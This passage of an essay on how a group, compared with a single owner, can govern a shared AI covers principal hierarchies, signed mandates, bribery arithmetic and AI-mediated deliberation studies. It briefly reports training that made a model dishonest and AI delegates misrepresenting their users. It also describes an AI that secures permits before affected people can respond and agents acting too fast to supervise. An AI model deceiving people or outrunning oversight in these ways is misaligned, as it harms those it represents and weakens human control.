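One answer to these problems is to publish who outranks whom. Claude's constitution does this with its principal hierarchy, and OpenAI does something similar in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Zhang and colleagues describe the Model Spec as having five levels of authority, called root, system, developer, user and guideline. OpenAI's own rules are at the root and system levels. Businesses that build on the model give instructions at the developer level, and people who use their products give instructions at the user level. Guidelines are defaults that the higher levels can change.

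A group can use such levels to put its agreed decisions above the wishes of individual members. The alliance could enter its charter and vote results at the developer level and let members make requests as users. If a member then asks the AI to delay the port, the vote takes priority. An outsider also can't gain authority just by claiming to be important. But the levels don't help when two equal members disagree about what the vote meant, because both are writing as users.

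These published orders also show that customers share control with the supplier. A supplier can forbid a state to use its model for policing or defence in a way the state's own government has approved. The owner can face the same limit. His AI may try to do what he wants in most matters but refuse an order that breaks the supplier's rules, so neither side's AI is purely intent-aligned.

A supplier can also change how well an AI serves its customers without forbidding anything. Li and Shi give an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had trained the previous version on exercises in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, but found that these exercises contributed to dishonesty. It dropped them, and the new version was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

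A change like this would affect the alliance and the owner equally at first. The owner could switch to another supplier the same day, but the alliance would have to vote first. Some of its members might also like the supplier's rules. If the supplier refused to help dredge the coast, the three members who oppose the port would have a good reason to keep the contract. Either side could gain more independence by running a model on its own computers, if it could find one as good.

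### Verified mandates

The alliance can also make its orders harder to forge or misread by giving the AI a verified list of who may decide what, though results with current models are mixed. Yang and colleagues gave four models a verified list of users and their authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy in carrying out instructions rose 7 points for Qwen3-30B and fell 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for the other two models were too small to distinguish from chance.

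Another test gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles, and the instructions said to ignore titles. Three models did so, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by about 7 points. A model that defers to titles might give the alliance's chairwoman more weight than her single vote deserves.

An alliance is safer if it checks the authority behind an order before the order reaches its AI. Suppose each of seven members signs orders with a digital key, and a thief has a 2% chance of stealing any given key in a year. A sole owner with one key would face a 2% risk. If any one member's key is enough to command the alliance's AI, the alliance's risk is about 13%. But if the system accepts only orders with four signatures, the risk falls to about 1 in 190,000, as long as the thefts are independent.

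Collecting four signatures for every order would be slow, so the alliance might require them only for changes to the mandate. The owner can get some of the same protection by keeping several keys in different places and requiring more than one of them. This doesn't protect him from his own mistakes, because he holds all the keys.

Signatures prove who approved an order, but not what the order means. If four members sign an instruction to develop the coast sensibly, the AI has as much room to interpret it as it would without the signatures. A mandate for "two berths, on the southern side" would leave much less ambiguity for a rival to exploit, but the members would first have to agree on those details, which vague wording had let them avoid.

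### One owner or four of seven members

In the earlier example, a rival with an independent 20% chance of fooling each person had only about a 3% chance of fooling four of the alliance's seven members. But the alliance is much more vulnerable when its members are already divided. Suppose it has voted four to three to build the port, and the rival wants to reverse that decision. Three members already agree with him, so he needs to fool only one of the other four, and his chance of success is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). If overturning the decision takes five votes, he needs to fool two of the four, and his chance falls to 18%, slightly below his 20% chance with the owner. The table below gives the chance of success under different rules.

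| What the rival wants | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| To change the owner's mind | 20% |
| To get four votes when no member agrees with him | 3% |
| To get four votes when three members already agree | 59% |
| To get five votes when three members already agree | 18% |
| To get six votes when three members already agree | 3% |

A higher threshold therefore protects decisions the alliance has already made, but it also makes it harder for the members to correct their AI. They could set different thresholds, such as five votes to reverse a decision but only four to tell the AI that it has misunderstood one. They would then need a way to stop people from presenting a reversal as a correction.

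A group can also be cheaper to bribe. Suppose a decision would cost the owner 70, or each of the alliance's seven members 10. A rival would have to offer the owner more than 70, but could buy four members' votes for a little over 40. Ernesto Dal Bó showed in 2007 that the rival might pay far less. Suppose he promises each member 11 for voting his way if her vote decides the result, and 0.1 if it doesn't. Each member then does better by voting his way, whatever the others do. All seven vote for the proposal, so no single vote is decisive and he pays only 0.7 in total.

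This scheme works only if the briber can see how each member voted, so a secret ballot is a good defence. The members could also agree beforehand to reject such offers and punish anyone who accepts one. Neither defence helps if all seven rely on the same AI to summarise the evidence before they vote, because the rival may then need to deceive only that AI.

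## Whether AI can make collective decisions cheap

An AI that all seven members rely on is a tempting target for a rival, but it might also help them agree much sooner. Decisions can take a very long time when everyone affected has a say. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a new US rule for allocating donor kidneys, which doctors and patient groups praised but which took 20 years to reach.

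Economists use the term transaction costs for the effort of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. Coase argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and his neighbour could settle their dispute without a regulator. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of AI agents in markets, predicts that such agents will reduce these costs dramatically. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, says the costs are already collapsing. If so, the AI that speeds up the owner could speed up the alliance too. But the alliance's members have to agree about the same coast, whereas a buyer who dislikes one seller's terms can often go to another.

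AI could help a group with many values make decisions by drafting a statement that all its members can endorse, by reducing a large population's views to a few statements, or by voting and bargaining on each member's behalf.

### Drafting common ground

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system they call the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works like a mediator who meets each person privately:

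1. Each member writes a short opinion on the question.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, judging by what she wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, using a voting rule that keeps near-copies from splitting the vote, and shows the members the leading drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts and criticise the winner in writing. The system then drafts revised versions, and the members vote again.

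The AI might draft a plan for the alliance with two berths on the southern side and a permanent ban on ships in the northern bay. It could compare dozens of such compromises before taking up any of the members' time.

The experiments involved 5,734 British adults, mostly in groups of about five, who spent around 15 minutes on each question. In 75 groups, one participant also acted as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Members chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so an experienced diplomat might have done better.

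The process also brought people's views closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides to turn a 3–2 split into a 4–1 split widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect was equivalent to one such change in every five groups. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, did not converge.

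The machine's statements reflected both majority and minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly left out the expert testimony that usually takes up part of such events.

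Participants only had to endorse a statement. They didn't have to pay for a policy or obey it, and endorsing a statement about the retirement age is easier than retiring later. The alliance's vote on the port, by contrast, would create winners and losers.

The machine wrote its statements within seconds, whereas human mediators took several minutes. Participants therefore spent most of the 15 minutes writing, reading and ranking, and a faster model would not shorten that time.

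Larger groups raise other difficulties. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that a statement meant to please thousands may be short and bland, and that nobody can easily check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes invented ones. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time in two further rounds. People could inspect the statements at every level. The essay says this idea still needs testing.

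### A few statements for many people

A population may have no single statement worth agreeing on. Sara Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, which looks for a small set of statements that represents people's views in proportion to how many hold them.

Suppose 1,000 people have written down their opinions and the method has to produce five statements. An AI first looks for a statement that some group of 200 people would all rate highly, predicting their ratings from what they wrote. It sets those 200 aside and repeats the search among the other 800 until everyone has a statement. If the AI searches and predicts well enough, then for any statement that 200 people would all rate highly, at least one of them will get a statement they like at least as much.

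Fish and colleagues tried the method on a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Of 100 participants, 93 felt that the five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. This doesn't show that the participants could have agreed on what to do.

The five groups would still have to settle their differences, but they would have far fewer. Five statements form only ten pairs that might conflict, compared with 499,500 pairs among 1,000 separate opinions. The method would do little for the alliance, whose seven members already know that some want a port and some don't. It could be much more useful to a state or a large cooperative.

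In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) note that an AI regulator could respond faster by using people's past preferences to guess what the public would approve. They object that an agent that guesses this way isn't accountable to the public, and that the method assumes preferences stay the same as circumstances change.

### Delegates that bargain

Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity, he imagines giving everyone an AI advocate. Each advocate would learn what its user wants and negotiate with other advocates in a split second. The parents of a child with asthma could charge delivery trucks a fee to use their street, and 10,000 residents could form a coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly. The advocates would bargain over money in commercial matters, but each person would have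 an equal vote on questions of community values.

A single member might block a deal for everyone else by demanding an absurd price. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which each member privately states the lowest payment she would accept and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that members do best by being honest, because exaggerating can make the deal fail and everyone receives the same price anyway.

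That argument depends on how the club sets its price. Suppose the owner wants to lay a pipeline across the club's land and would pay up to 84. The seven members would accept 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 respectively. If they must all receive the same amount, and each must find it acceptable, the club asks for 7 × 10, or 70, and the owner pays. The member who would accept 4 gains nothing by claiming 6, because each member still receives 10. But the member who needs 10 could claim 11 and raise the total to 77, which the owner would still pay.

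Krier would discourage persistent holdouts by charging a regular fee on the price they claim. At 10% a year, falsely claiming 11 instead of 10 would cost this member an extra 0.1 a year. But she would also pay 1 a year for honestly claiming 10, even if she named that price because she loves the coast. The essay is a proposal and reports no trial. It also acknowledges the problem, raised by Acemoglu, that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it.

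*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when people used AI agents as delegates on a public website. Each user's agent interviews her and keeps notes on her views. It can then join discussions without her, write an opinion in her name, propose statements for the group and rank other agents' statements. She can correct anything it writes, and a weekly email shows her the action most likely to misrepresent her.

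By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the wording of opinions was within each discussion. Opinions were more alike when agents wrote them from their notes (an average similarity of 0.745) than when agents first interviewed their users on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The agents may have been filling gaps in their notes with their models' usual answers.

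Similar wording doesn't prove that an agent misread its user, and only 33 of the opinions in the comparison came from topic interviews. But longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on more varied models, wrote opinions that were just as alike. A fairer test would be whether a delegate leads the group to the same outcome as its user would have by taking part, which is the standard Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025. According to Low and colleagues, Jarrett's team also showed that current models can approximate this.

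Misreading a member's wishes is more likely to change the result when the vote is close. Suppose each of the alliance's delegates has an independent 10% chance of voting against its user's wishes. A true majority of 6–1 then has about a 1% chance of losing, while a majority of 4–3 has a 26% chance. The alliance could let delegates settle lopsided questions and ask the members when a vote is close. But if the delegates all run on the same model, they might make the same mistake together and produce a large majority that the members don't share.

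Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten discussions, using two language models as judges. No method was best at producing both statements that participants would recognise as their own and statements specific enough to act on. The alliance faces the same choice between vague and precise instructions.

### How the cost grows with the group

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how much agents may need to communicate to reach agreement. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, consider M tasks. Each agent estimates how good each task's outcome will be. The agents agree if, on every task, any two estimates differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

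He proves that, in some cases, every possible method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

The owner and his AI are two agents, so N² is 4. The alliance's seven members and their AI are eight agents, so N² is 64, and this minimum is 16 times as large for the same tasks and precision. If each member also had a delegate that had to agree with everyone else, there would be 15 agents, and the minimum would be about 56 times the owner's. Increasing precision by reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the minimum.

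These figures apply to the hardest cases and measure bits rather than time. Even 56 times as many messages may take no noticeable time if AIs exchange most of them, but a factor of 16 could matter a great deal if the members have to read and answer them.

Nayebi also describes a procedure by which fully rational agents with unlimited computing power always reach agreement. The number of messages it needs is at most proportional to

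M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²),

where D is the largest number of possible situations in any task. Going from two agents to eight multiplies the second term by 4⁷, or 16,384. This is a ceiling, and an actual group may need far fewer messages.

When agents have limited computing power, the upper bound on the number of steps can be enormous. In one of Nayebi's examples, two agents with a single task and loose standards of agreement could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. That result would also apply to the owner and his AI, so it doesn't put the alliance at a special disadvantage.

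Nayebi advises people to agree on fewer objectives, set priorities or delegate. This supports a short standing mandate for the alliance. If the members have to agree on ten matters instead of a hundred, the minimum falls by 90%.

### Conflicts and trust

In Nayebi's model, agreement means the agents expect the same things. The alliance's members could all agree that a port would earn 10 million a year and drive away half the birds, yet still disagree about whether to build it. A mediator can correct false beliefs and find compromises nobody had thought of. If no compromise satisfies all seven, any decision will still go against some of them.

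AI might shorten the delays that Alesina and Drazen describe, which depend on the factions not knowing who suffers more from waiting. The factions could let an AI examine their accounts in confidence and announce only which one suffers more. But that faction would expect to pay the larger share, so it has a reason to refuse or to hide some of its losses.

Members also have to trust the mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. The study didn't test whether seeing what the AI wrote would change their minds. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) discusses critics who think people must not only endorse the final statement but also be able to trace how the system used their contributions and challenge how it represented them.

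The Habermas Machine could be unfair even if it counted every predicted vote equally, because it may predict some people's votes better than others'. A member who writes clearly in standard English might get a more accurate prediction than one who doesn't. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests letting people see and correct the predictions. This would make the system fairer but take more of the members' time.

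### Control during development

Members can also influence an AI before it starts work. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list several stages at which the people a system affects could have a say:

- whether anyone should build the system for this purpose at all
- which data to collect and use
- who labels the data, and how to combine labels that conflict
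- which type of model to use, since this affects cost and how easily people can understand its decisions
- what to train the system to achieve
- how it behaves once it is running

They propose analysing these decisions with social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways of combining preferences. They don't test any procedure. They also point out that some people's preferences may deserve more weight than others' at a given stage, and argue that the weights should be chosen democratically too.

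If the alliance spent 14 days on each of the six stages in turn, it would need 84 days. The owner could make the same choices alone in much less time. But the alliance's members might have fewer disputes later, because they would have settled some of them while designing the system. Only a group that builds or adapts its own AI can do this. A group that buys a finished model can still decide whether to use it and what instructions to give it, but the supplier has already made most of the other choices.

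Edelman and colleagues argue that institutions need to change along with AI. An AI can do exactly what its company wants and still harm everyone else, and democratic rules may take years to catch up. In one of their examples, a powerful company's AI obtains permits for a project before the many people it will displace can respond. They expect countries that keep making decisions at human speed to miss many of the benefits of AI and perhaps struggle to compete.

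They propose recording why people want things as well as what they want. One method, by Klingefjord and colleagues, starts by interviewing people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in a given situation, and software combines their judgements into a map. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value had not won.

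Such a map might let the alliance hold fewer votes. If an AI knows that one opponent of the port worries about nesting birds and another about noise, it can look for a quiet site away from the nests before it asks anyone to vote again. But the more the AI decides from the map alone, the less the members can correct it. Edelman and colleagues leave open how such agents could stay legitimate if they acted too fast for people to supervise.

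### The slowest step

The owner can use AI to prepare his decisions too, so the alliance doesn't catch up just by deciding faster than before. In the earlier example, each decision took the alliance 14 days and the owner 4, and half of the work had to wait. Suppose the alliance spends 10 of its 14 days preparing and the other 4 thinking and voting, while the owner spends 3 days preparing and 1 day thinking. AI shortens the preparation but not the thinking.

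| Decisions a year | Preparation | Decisions that people approve | Alliance's lost days | Owner's lost days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Without AI | 6 | 42 | 12 | 30 |
| 6 | Ten times faster | 6 | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| 60 | Ten times faster | 60 | 150 | 39 | 111 |
| 60 | Ten times faster | 6 | 42 | 12 | 30 |
| 60 | Almost instant | 6 | 12 | 3 | 9 |

If the number of decisions stays the same, AI reduces the gap from 30 days a year to 11. But if events also move ten times as fast and people still approve every decision, the gap grows to 111 days. The members then take up most of the time, because each decision needs four days of their attention and one day of preparation.

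If both sides keep only six of the sixty decisions for themselves, the gap returns to 30 days. If preparation also becomes almost instant, the gap falls to 9 days, or about 2.5% of the year. The alliance can therefore stay close to the owner as long as its AI handles the other 54 decisions in a way the members accept.

But six may not be enough. If there are ten times as many decisions in a year, there may also be ten times as many that the members care deeply about, such as whether to build on the coast or go to war. The owner will want to think about some of these too, but he can hand over the rest without asking anyone. In the alliance, the three members who oppose the port may not be willing to let a delegate choose its location.
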